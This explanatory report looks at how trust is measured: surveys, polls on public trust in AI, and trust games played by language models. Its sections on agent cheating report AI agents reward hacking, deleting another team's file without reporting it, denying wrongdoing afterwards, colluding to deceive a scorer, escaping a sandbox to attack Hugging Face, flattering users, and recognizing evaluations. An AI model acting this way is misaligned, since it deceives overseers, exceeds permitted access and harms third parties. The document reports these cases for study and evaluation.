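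Other studies of feeds often measure something narrower than trust in people generally. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (2024), for example, reports that reordering news comments increased perceived trustworthiness. No field trial of comparable size appears to have given people an AI assistant and measured their trust in one another.

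### Predicting the answers instead of asking

Surveying 70,000 people for every test is slow. A company could instead survey some users, train a model to predict their answers from their behaviour on the platform, and apply the model to everyone else. Lubin and Gilbert allow for this, since they think companies will need survey answers, if only as "a training set for other correlated metrics".

Such a model relies on whatever correlates with trusting answers, including things that have nothing to do with why people trust. Its predictions can be accurate until the company starts changing the product to raise them. Suppose that 50% of users who often thank strangers in the comments give the trusting answer, compared with 30% of other users. The company adds a one-tap "thank you" button, which moves a tenth of all users from the second group to the first. Predicted trust rises by 0.1 × 20 =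 2 percentage points, even if nobody trusts strangers more than before. The company would need a survey to discover the error, and it adopted the model to avoid running surveys.

Stray and colleagues found a simple example of the problem when one of their classifiers, meant to identify nuanced comments, turned out to respond mostly to length. They removed it. A feed tuned to that classifier would have promoted long comments.

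They also tested a feed for which a language model predicted how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. The feed favoured posts for which the lower of the two ratings was high. The researchers did not systematically check these ratings against real people's opinions. Of the five feeds, this one had the smallest estimated effect on polarization, although the differences between feeds could be due to chance. The researchers could estimate this effect because they still surveyed participants about their attitudes. If they had judged the feed by the language model's ratings, it would have looked successful because it was designed to favour posts with high ratings.

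Predictions could still help a company decide which features to test more thoroughly. The final decision should be based on new answers from randomly chosen people whose earlier answers were not used to train the model.

### Respondents who may not be people

Even a real survey can now contain answers from AI systems. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes online surveys on its own. It escaped detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human.

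In a randomized trial, some of the error cancels out. If 2% of the answers in both groups come from AI systems that always choose the trusting answer, both scores rise by about 1.3 points and the difference between them hardly changes. But if the new feature made automated accounts easier to run, that 2% could appear only in the group with the feature, which would be enough to hide a one-point fall. Heavy contamination also makes real effects harder to detect, even when it is equal in both groups. If AI systems gave a fifth of the answers in each group, a one-point fall among people would appear as 0.8 points, and evaluators would need about 55,000 respondents per group instead of 35,000.

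Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a newer study that found little sign of it so far. Two of that study's authors work for Prolific, a company that recruits survey respondents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), who also include a Prolific employee, agree that bad survey data are a problem but argue that Westwood overstates the danger from AI and confuses several risks. Human fraud may be the larger problem for now. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes people who trade tips on getting into paid surveys and says many apparent bots are people abroad who speak little English.

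Trick questions are a weak defence against an AI system that can answer them, so it is better to check who is responding. Researchers can verify respondents' identities, or recruit them by post from a list of addresses instead of letting anyone sign up. A platform has an advantage because it can invite a random sample of accounts with a long history of ordinary use, and it need not pay enough to attract fraudsters. Evaluators could then interview some of the same people by phone or in person and compare the answers. None of this fully solves the problem of a genuine user who lets an AI assistant fill in the survey, since the answer might not reflect the user's opinion of other people.

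### Adoption

No company appears to have publicly adopted the generalized-trust question to test its products. That is weak evidence about what companies do privately, since they publish few of their experiments. Lubin and Gilbert cite reporting that platforms have sometimes used surveys when deciding to scale back harmful features, but outsiders know about these decisions mainly from journalists and leaked documents.

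Companies could run this test without waiting for a law, because they already have the users, the survey tools and the holdout groups. Independent researchers would find it much harder. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to recruit 9,386 participants, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. They say they nearly exhausted the capacity of the American market research industry for a few weeks. A test that could reliably detect a one-point change in the share of trusting answers would need more than seven times as many participants as they recruited, and all of them would have to answer the question.

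## Public trust in AI as a measure of success

Pollsters ask whether people trust AI, and many governments and companies want more people to say yes. In Britain, about half of adults use AI every week, but fewer than one in five trust it to make decisions or take actions. It is hard to tell from such polls whether people trust AI too little or too much, partly because most ask about AI or its makers as a group, while individual systems behave very differently. In safety tests published in December 2026, some AI agents cheated in less than 1% of runs and others in more than 60%.

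### What pollsters ask

Polls on trust in AI measure trust in different things. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* compares how people in more than 30 countries responded in 2025 to eight statements about AI, including whether they trusted it and whether it made them nervous. Respondents in Indonesia and China were among the most positive, and those in Japan were consistently among the least. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center asked about trust in regulators instead. Across those countries, a median of 53% of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

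AI companies and their leaders do badly in public surveys. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and America in which people were wary of AI and trusted its makers even less. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. But people can dislike a company without distrusting it. Someone may resent a company's wealth, or fear for their job, and still expect its software to work.

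The questions also vary in how specific they are. In *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026), YouGov asked Britons whether AI companies could control their models and stop people from using them to hack confidential data. In *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), it asked Americans to rate the trustworthiness of the leaders of major AI companies. The British question comes closer to Hardin's formula, in which A trusts B to do X, because it specifies what the companies would be trusted to do. A respondent could reasonably think that an AI executive is honest and still doubt that anyone can control the company's models.

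Both questions treat the companies as a group. A respondent who trusts one company and distrusts another has to combine those opinions into one answer, and the pollster can't tell how.

### Using AI without trusting it

Several British surveys covered both use of AI and attitudes to it. In December 2025, YouGov found that 34% of adults used AI frequently and 37% never did. DSIT, the government department for science and technology, asked about use in the last three months in its 2025–26 survey. The polling company Verian asked about use for particular purposes in *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose*.

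| Survey | Use | Trust or concern |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 34% use AI frequently | 18% trust it to make decisions or take actions |
| DSIT | 59% used generative AI in the last three months | 74% are concerned that its information might be inaccurate |
| Verian | Nearly 70% use it for at least one purpose | 72% are concerned about it replacing human judgement in critical decisions |

Many people who worry about AI also use it. Verian found that 38% of adults were very concerned about people becoming dependent on AI. Of that group, 68% used AI tools at least occasionally and 21% used them every day. In a more recent poll, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, half of Britons used AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust.

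This need not be inconsistent, since people can ask a chatbot to draft a letter and then read it before sending it. In the December survey, 72% of Britons said they would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval, which does not rule out using it with approval. O'Neill made a similar point about Britons who told pollsters that they distrusted companies and went on drinking tap water. People can often check what AI produces, though, so using it may show even less trust than drinking the water did.

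Using AI more doesn't seem to remove people's doubts about it. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* quotes Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy who co-wrote the research, as saying that "even the people who use it most are ambivalent". Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people using AI weekly, across the countries it surveyed, had risen from 18% to 34% in a year. Much of that growth may reflect cheaper or more useful tools, or an employer's instructions, even though a developer could cite it as evidence of rising trust.

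Countries where people trust AI more also tend to use it more. Stanford HAI compared trust in AI with the share of workers who intentionally used it, and found that India and Nigeria ranked highest on both, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic were low on both. Trust may encourage people to use AI, but using it successfully may also build trust, and a young workforce could raise both.

### Trust as a policy goal

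Some policy documents treat public trust as something to increase. *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order of February 2019, states that the United States must "foster public trust and confidence in AI technologies" to realise their full potential. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, asks in *What the UK Thinks About AI* how the government can "build justified trust to accelerate the adoption" of socially useful AI.

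The institute commissioned Ipsos to survey 3,727 British adults in May and June 2025. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, a quarter used AI every week and nearly half had never used it. Lack of trust was the most common barrier to using it, cited by 38%. Among people aged 65 to 74, 41% thought of AI mainly as a risk, compared with 20% of those aged 25 to 34.

The argument for raising trust is that some of this caution harms people. If an AI system reads scans more accurately than the available doctors, a patient who refuses its use makes the same kind of mistake as someone who refuses a safe vaccine. Experts are also far more optimistic than the public. In American surveys cited by Stanford HAI, 84% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. For school education, the figures were 61% and 24%. If the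 experts are right, the public underestimates how much AI will help in these areas.

AI experts may be wrong to be optimistic. They know more about the technology than most people, but their careers also depend on it, and they are not necessarily experts on schools or hospitals. Their optimism is also about AI's long-run effects, and a person can expect great benefits by 2045 and still be right to distrust today's chatbots.

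The 38% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it records the reasons people gave, and someone with no use for AI might still choose "lack of trust" from a list. More trust would not necessarily lead to much more use, since so many people already use AI despite their doubts.

A more basic objection is that trust should follow trustworthiness. City AM's *Britain is using AI, but wants a human boss* quotes Matthew Ringelheim, who leads AI work at the consultancy EY in Britain and Ireland, as saying that "trust is not keeping pace with technological capability". But capability is only one part of trustworthiness. A more capable agent may do a job better but may also be better at hiding that it cheated. Trust should keep pace with both competence and commitment, and it's quite possible for competence to improve faster.

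The Blair Institute's word "justified" partly answers this objection, since more justified trust is hard to object to. But a government that measures success by counting how many people trust AI, or how many have adopted it, will record the same progress whether or not the new trust is justified. By contrast, the stated purpose of the European Union's AI Act includes promoting the uptake of "trustworthy" AI. That at least makes whether the systems deserve trust part of the goal, though regulators still have to determine which systems qualify.

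### How often AI agents cheat

One way to find out is to give AI agents a chance to cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, does this in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the testers run each model five times through each of 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. They count how often it reward hacks, which means fooling the scoring system instead of doing the job properly, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

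Testing whether an agent cheats comes close to measuring trustworthiness in the sense we use for people, because someone is relying on the agent and it could gain by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

The order near the top is less certain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. With roughly 125 runs per model, a rate of 0.8% may represent a single run. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and publishes the data, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers.

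Results also vary widely between models from the same company. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0% and 19.5% of runs, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. Even a brand survey that asked about Google and Anthropic separately would therefore combine models that behave quite differently.

A single test also doesn't settle which models to trust. Gray Swan also tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test. It might be sensible to choose one model for summarising unfamiliar websites and another for tidying a company's files.

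Britain's AI Security Institute found that AI agents cheated in its tests of hacking skills. It classed an agent as cheating if it went outside the task's permitted scope or did something the rules banned. None of the institute's instructions told the agents to cheat. The institute used an AI monitor to read the records of each agent's actions, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

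According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute ran 475 tests per model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of them, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. These models are older than the best ones on Gray Swan's list, and the tasks were different, so comparing the two sets of rates can't show how much agents have improved. When the testers asked afterwards, most of the models did not admit to doing anything wrong. This matters for polls because asking an agent whether it followed the rules is one of the few checks an ordinary user has.

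### Whether users would notice

Polls could still track conduct if people noticed when an agent cheated and changed their opinion of it. A rough calculation suggests that most of them would not notice. Gray Swan designed its scenarios to offer loopholes, and everyday tasks offer fewer. Suppose that one task in ten contains such a loophole, and that a user notices one cheat in ten. If *c* is the model's cheating rate in the tests, the chance that a user notices at least one cheat over 100 tasks is

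1 − (1 − *c*/100)¹⁰⁰.

| Model | Cheating rate in the tests | Chance of noticing a cheat in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 4% |
| Best Gemini 4 model | 8.0% | 8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 47% |

Under these invented assumptions, more than half of the people who gave 100 tasks to the worst model would have noticed nothing. A poll of each model's users could distinguish the worst models from the best, but it would need thousands of respondents to distinguish a 4% model from an 8% one. A poll on "AI companies" could not make either distinction.

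Some evidence suggests that people miss AI's errors, although it concerns facts and not cheating. In YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, one in nine of those who used AI to find facts every day said they had never seen it make something up. A few may have been lucky or asked only easy questions, but others may not be checking the answers.

News coverage can inform people who have no direct experience with AI, but unevenly. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents also escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone who read about this had good reason to trust OpenAI's agents less. By December, OpenAI's newest model had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list, so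 an opinion formed in July could be out of date. A poll on AI companies in general would also have counted the lost trust against OpenAI's competitors.

To test whether trust in AI is warranted, pollsters would have to ask whether people trust named models with particular tasks, such as reorganising their files unsupervised. Researchers could then compare the answers with each model's cheating rate on similar tasks, which would be the AI counterpart of comparing survey trust with the rate at which lost wallets are returned. None of the polls described here allow this comparison.

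### Making a chatbot seem more human

If the public can't easily judge conduct, developers may be tempted to raise trust by other means, such as making a chatbot seem more human. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, running two experiments with 3,500 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with the model about everyday topics such as food and then described what made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their point of view and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. When asked about the future, 76% said they would prefer a more humanlike AI.

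The researchers used these answers to design four versions of the chatbot for the second experiment, with 400 people in each of Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They varied two things:

- its appearance and style, so that the humanlike version had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, an informal tone and replies of varying speed and length
- its social behaviour, so that the humanlike version was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user

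All participants knew they were talking to an AI. Those who got the most humanlike version rated it 0.39 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than those who got the most machinelike one. They also sent more messages, by 0.25 standard deviations.

The participants then played a trust game for real stakes, in which they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot. The average amount they entrusted differed by only 0.002 standard deviations between the two versions. With about 600 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.12, so the humanlike design can't have had more than a small effect on average.

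This is good evidence that a friendly manner alone does not make people hand over their money. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that the humanlike version did not seem more competent or intelligent to participants, and suggest that people still judged whether the AI could help them. If so, participants did roughly what O'Neill recommends and ignored a cue that was irrelevant to trustworthiness.

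The experiment used short, written chats about harmless subjects, and people who consult a chatbot about their health for months may respond differently. As with human players, the number of points a person entrusts may reflect willingness to take risks as well as trust.

Results for individual countries were less uniform. In Brazil, humanlike design made people say they trusted AI more and made them more willing to use it again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with the human name and informal style but without the warmth had the opposite effects. One explanation the researchers offer is that Japanese users are familiar with humanlike machines and so are quicker to sense something false.

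These local effects need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. Each country had only about 100 people per version, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Self-reported trust alone involved 18 comparisons (three versions against the most machinelike one, in six countries), and chance would make about one of them "significant". The reported changes were also in how much trust people said they had, and the paper does not single out either country for a change in the points people entrusted.

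If the local effects are real, though, the average is less reassuring than it seems, because a developer can give different users different chatbots. It could offer the friendly version in Brazil and the plain one in Japan, and its trust score would go up in one country without going down in the other, even though the underlying model was equally reliable in both. It could also adjust the chatbot's manner to each user.

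### When OpenAI rewarded approval

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues chose their four designs in advance. An AI developer can instead train a model towards whatever users react well to, and OpenAI did something like this with a later version of the same model. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions.

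OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In this stage of training, the model produces answers, receives a score for each one and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. The score combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

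A small example shows how adding a signal can tip the balance. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 5 for quality and 9 for approval. If approval has a weight of *w* and quality has the rest, the totals are

honest: 8(1 − *w*) + 5*w* = 8 − 3*w*

flattering: 5(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 5 + 4*w*.

The honest answer scores higher as long as *w* is below 3/7, or about 0.43, so raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.45 makes training favour flattery over honesty. Such a small increase could change behaviour a lot, even if every earlier increase had seemed harmless. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

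OpenAI's tests before the release did not prevent the mistake. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the good results and later called this the wrong decision. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the test results were good.

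The signal measured approval rather than trust. A thumbs-up means that someone liked an answer, not that they would rely on it, and people often enjoy flattery without believing it. The case therefore does not prove that rewarding a model for trust would produce the same result. Users who recognise flattery might give the model a lower trust rating, and training on that rating would then discourage flattery.

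But a trust rating would share the weakness that mattered here, because it would also come from people who often can't check the answer. Someone with a bad business plan may well put more trust in an adviser who praises it, at least until the business fails. By then, the rating will already be in the training data. When OpenAI announced the withdrawal, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

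## Language models given trust questionnaires and trust games

Researchers also give trust questionnaires and trust games to language models. These tests concern a model's trust in others or its own trustworthiness, not people's trust in the model. As with people, the measures often disagree. In one experiment, training made a model's questionnaire answers express much more distrust of people, but the model then sent those same people more money. None of the studies described here shows that a model's score predicts how it behaves in real work.

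### Why researchers test models this way

One reason to give language models trust games is to study people cheaply. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, describes how economists can simulate thousands of players before they pay any human ones. In 2024, Xie and colleagues simulated trust game players by giving each model 53 invented personas. The models generally sent money, and the researchers read their written reasoning to check that the amounts weren't random. But *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), which recounts the study, warns that such reasoning does not reliably explain a model's choices.

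The other reason is that models increasingly act for people and deal with other models. A shopping assistant has to decide which sellers to pay in advance, and its user has to rely on it to spend the money as agreed. In a trust game, the amount a model sends is meant to measure its trust, and the share it returns its trustworthiness. Most of the studies here measure only the amount sent.

The share returned is also weaker evidence about a model than about a person, because a model that returns money gives up nothing unless its training or instructions reward it for keeping money. A generous return may show only that the model has learned how a decent player behaves, not what it would do if it were rewarded for cheating.

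### How instructions and wording change the score

Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, had models play ten rounds as the sender. The receiver was a simple program that always returned the same share of the tripled money. The table shows what two of the models earned, as a fraction of the maximum possible against that receiver.

| Model and instruction | Receiver returns nothing | Receiver returns half | Receiver returns everything |
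|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, maximize profit | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| o3-mini, seek risk | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1, maximize profit | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1, seek risk | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A sender who keeps the $10 in each of the ten rounds ends with $100. The maximum is $150 if the receiver returns half and $300 if it returns everything, so keeping all the money earns 67% or 33% of the maximum. When told to maximize profit, OpenAI's o3-mini kept almost all the money. When told to seek risk, it sent everything to a receiver that never gave anything back, and finished with nothing. DeepSeek-R1 tended to test the receiver first and then adjust.

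Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle repeated games better. Still, a single instruction moved o3-mini from sending almost nothing to sending everything, so the amount sent was hardly a fixed trait of the model. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard in late 2023 and early 2024, and similarly found that telling a model to play as a selfish or an unselfish person made more difference than which model it was. A developer rewarded for a high trust-game score could probably raise it by adding one sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

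The wording of a game can change how a language model plays it, even when the payoffs stay the same. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, reworded seven economic games, including the trust game, without changing the payoffs, for example by calling someone "Employee 47" instead of "Player A". They fitted a statistical model to a language model's choices under some wordings and used it to predict the choices under another. The predictions were often worse than those of a statistical model fitted directly to the new wording. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, was more consistent than the other language models tested. But real work differs from a trust game far more than these rewordings differ from each other, so even a model that plays consistently may behave differently at work.

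### Three measures of trust between models

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, compared a questionnaire with two measures of behaviour. They paired two copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3) and tried to make one copy trust the other without giving it evidence that its partner was reliable. In some versions the two copies had a short friendly chat. In others, the researchers inserted a friendly conversation they had written, or used the system prompt to tell the first copy that the two had a relationship, such as a long collaboration. Some versions combined the chat with the system prompt.

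They then measured trust in three ways:

- a questionnaire of 18 items, which psychologists developed for close relationships and which covers trust in one partner, not in people generally
- 36 investment games, with stakes of $10, $1,000 or $100,000
- persuasion, meaning how often the model changed its answer to a contested question, or its choice between two politicians, after the partner argued against it

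The partner's argument was the same in every version, so the content of the argument could not explain any increase in persuasion.

After friendly conversation, GPT-4o and Gemini reported much more faith in the partner, while DeepSeek's answers barely changed. In the investment games, only Gemini invested clearly more, and DeepSeek invested less when the stakes were high. But every method of building trust made the models easier to persuade.

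Buyl and colleagues then ranked the versions by how much each one raised each measure. The rankings were very similar for measures of the same kind. For instance, a version that did well with small stakes usually did well with large ones. Correlations between different kinds of measure ranged from low to strongly negative. Combining the chat with the system prompt had the largest effect on persuasion and the worst results in the investment games. A developer who checked only the games could therefore miss a change that made the model much easier to manipulate.

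These correlations compare ways of building trust, averaged across three models. They don't show whether models that trust more in general are harder or easier to persuade. Some scores also had little room to rise, since GPT-4o scored 79% in the low-stakes games before any trust-building.

Buyl and colleagues suspect that the high questionnaire scores come mainly from sycophancy. The partner itself asked the questions, such as whether the model had found it "thoroughly dependable", and the agreeable answer is yes. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. If the scores fell when a third party asked the same questions in private, sycophancy would be the likely reason.

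### Whether models act on their stated beliefs

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar gap when models play the part of people. The researchers asked two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 2 how characteristics such as age or openness affect trust. Each model then played the sender in a trust game as 50 invented people, and the researchers compared the ranking it had predicted, from least to most trusting, with the ranking in its own play.

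The median correlation across nine characteristics ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the question. Explaining the trust game before asking did not help. The figures are rough because some characteristics have very few categories. With two categories, such as being an American citizen or not, the correlation can only be 1 or −1.

Reminding the models of their own stated beliefs made the Llama models more consistent, but Gemma's correlation fell from 0.40 to about zero. The models' forecasts of their own moves over six rounds mostly got worse the further ahead they looked. All three are older models that answer without extended reasoning, and Mannekote and colleagues think reasoning models might do better. The experiment tests how well a model plays a character, not how it behaves as itself.

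### Models trained on accounts of exploitative users

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, varied how a model's training texts portrayed people and measured the effects. They generated thousands of articles, policy briefs and forum threads about how people use AI chatbots. These formed two sets covering the same tasks and settings, but most users wanted to help others in one set and to exploit them in the other. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on each set, and called the results "prosocial" and "antisocial" models. For comparison, they trained other copies on texts about misaligned AI, which acts against its developers' or users' intentions.

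The table gives the models' scores on a six-item scale of generalized trust, one version of which was adapted to measure trust in chatbot users. It also shows how much of $10 the models sent to a partner with no track record.

| Model | Trust in people (1 to 5) | Trust in chatbot users (1 to 5) | Sent to a person | Sent to a chatbot user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.00 | 3.67 | $1.54 | $0.42 |
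| Antisocial | 1.67 | 1.00 | $3.47 | $3.01 |
| Trained on texts about misaligned AI | 3.72 | 3.56 | $2.90 | $4.40 |

The antisocial models gave chatbot users the lowest possible trust score but sent them seven times as much money as the original model did. The increase in money sent to people in general is less certain, because the models from the three training runs sent quite different amounts (the standard error was $1.22).

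The extra training may have made the models send more regardless of what the texts said. The models trained on misaligned AI also sent more than the original, even though their trust scores hardly changed. The prosocial models sent more than the original too, and they sent more to people and chatbot users than the antisocial models did. The questionnaire and the game therefore both ranked the prosocial model as more trusting than the antisocial one, but gave conflicting results on how the antisocial model compared with the original. A developer who wants to know whether an update has made a model more trusting has to compare the updated model with the original.

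Kumar and colleagues also showed the models a record of the partner's ten previous exchanges. When a chatbot user had a good record, the prosocial and antisocial models both expected to get about $15 back if they sent $10. But the prosocial models sent about $8.60 and the antisocial ones only $3.70. The amount sent therefore depends on more than the expected return, as it does with human players.

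Kumar and colleagues also replaced the partner with a random device, much as economists use a lottery to detect a fear of betrayal. When the record was bad, the antisocial models sent $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. That looks like an aversion to being cheated, but sending so much to a device that rarely pays is also a poor choice. The prosocial models made a different mistake, sending nothing to a person after three bad exchanges but $4.30 after ten. Kumar and colleagues note that such transfers could be generosity, but they would be unwarranted as trust.

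The researchers also tested how the models behaved in a simulation where five agents fished from a shared lake. Each agent chose its catch privately and then discussed limits with the others. Groups of five original models kept the lake stocked for 12 months in all five runs. When one antisocial model replaced an original, all 15 groups ran out of fish early. The antisocial model broke its promise in 82% of the months that followed one. Groups of five models trained on misaligned AI also ran out of fish early in all 15 runs.

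The questionnaire thus gave some warning about the antisocial model but almost none about the one trained on misaligned AI. The amount sent was misleading here, since the original model sent the least and cooperated best. The comparison covers only three kinds of model, and the fishing agents had received some further training to reduce formatting errors. The lake is also simulated, though keeping a promise about a catch is closer to trustworthiness than sending money is.

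Several results did not hold when the researchers repeated the work on a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The prosocial version again sent more to an unfamiliar person ($3.40) than the antisocial version did ($1.10), but the original model sent $2.30, so antisocial training reduced the amount sent. The antisocial version also expected slightly more money back than the prosocial one. It again sent more to a device with a bad record than to a person with the same record, but the prosocial version sent the device even more. With Qwen, the prosocial version had sent the device less than the antisocial one did. In the fishing simulation, groups made up entirely of prosocial models all failed too. The finding that a model can become less trusting on questionnaires while sending more money in trust games therefore comes from Qwen alone.

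### Estimating what a model would return

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, turned to the receiver's side and tested 20 models. Their method resembles a game of telephone:

1. The researchers pick a starting rate of return, such as 20%, and use it to generate five past exchanges with some random variation.
2. They show these to the model and ask what fraction "Player B" will return next time.
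3. They use the answer to generate five new exchanges, and repeat this 30 times.

Five exchanges are too few to determine the rate, so each answer also reflects the model's general expectations. Over many rounds, the influence of the starting rate fades and the answers settle around those expectations.

In experiments with people, receivers return an average of 37% of the multiplied money. GPT-4.1's answers came closest to the human pattern, while those of GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast were lower. Yan and colleagues call the result a "trustworthiness prior", but they prompted the models to predict someone else's behaviour. An honest model could give a low answer because it predicts that other players will return little.

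The predictions were checked against conduct by having GPT-4.1 play the receiver. A forecast based on its own predictions had a typical error of 0.119, compared with 0.127 for one based on the human average and 0.161 for one that started with no expectation. The method therefore added little to the assumption that GPT-4.1 would play like a person. The published comparison covers only GPT-4.1, so it isn't evidence that GPT-5.2 would return less.

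GPT-4.1's predictions depended heavily on how the sender was described. It predicted that a sender described as neither warm nor competent would get back about 18% of the tripled money, and that one described as both would get back about 45%. The first sender would therefore lose money, getting back 55 cents for each dollar sent, while the second would gain, getting back $1.34. A single average would hide this difference.

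### When a model recognizes the test

Economists have run thousands of trust games, so models' training data very probably includes descriptions of them. A model that recognizes the game may give the answer it has learned to associate with a good player. It may also behave better because someone seems to be watching. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that models gave more in two other money games when told that a third party would observe their choices.

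Models can often tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but not that they use it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". It reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because a model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

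The evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes recent work showing that models that say they are being tested often behave more safely. A 2025 study found that inserting or removing such statements in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. But a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models found that doing so had little or no effect on their answers. The 2026 result is only partly reassuring, because a model may recognize a test without saying so, and deleting the statement does not stop the model from recognizing the test.

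A model could also behave worse if it thinks nothing in its scenario is real. Anthropic describes four incidents in cybersecurity tests in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a separate case in which agents under test took unauthorized action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, as of early August 2026, the researchers were not yet sure how far the agents had believed the scenario was fictional.

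### Checking a score against real work

A trust-game score would be useful if it predicted how a model behaves in real agent work. Yan and colleagues compared models' trust-game results with their results on three other benchmarks. Models whose predictions were closer to human behaviour tended to give riskier answers on a safety benchmark (*p* = 0.039). The other two benchmarks showed no significant relationship, so the one significant result could be due to chance. The comparison was also only between tests, so it doesn't show whether trust-game scores predict behaviour in real agent work.

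Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic simulation in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They placed models in the role of research assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real use. The AI Security Institute warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the current method might not catch this.

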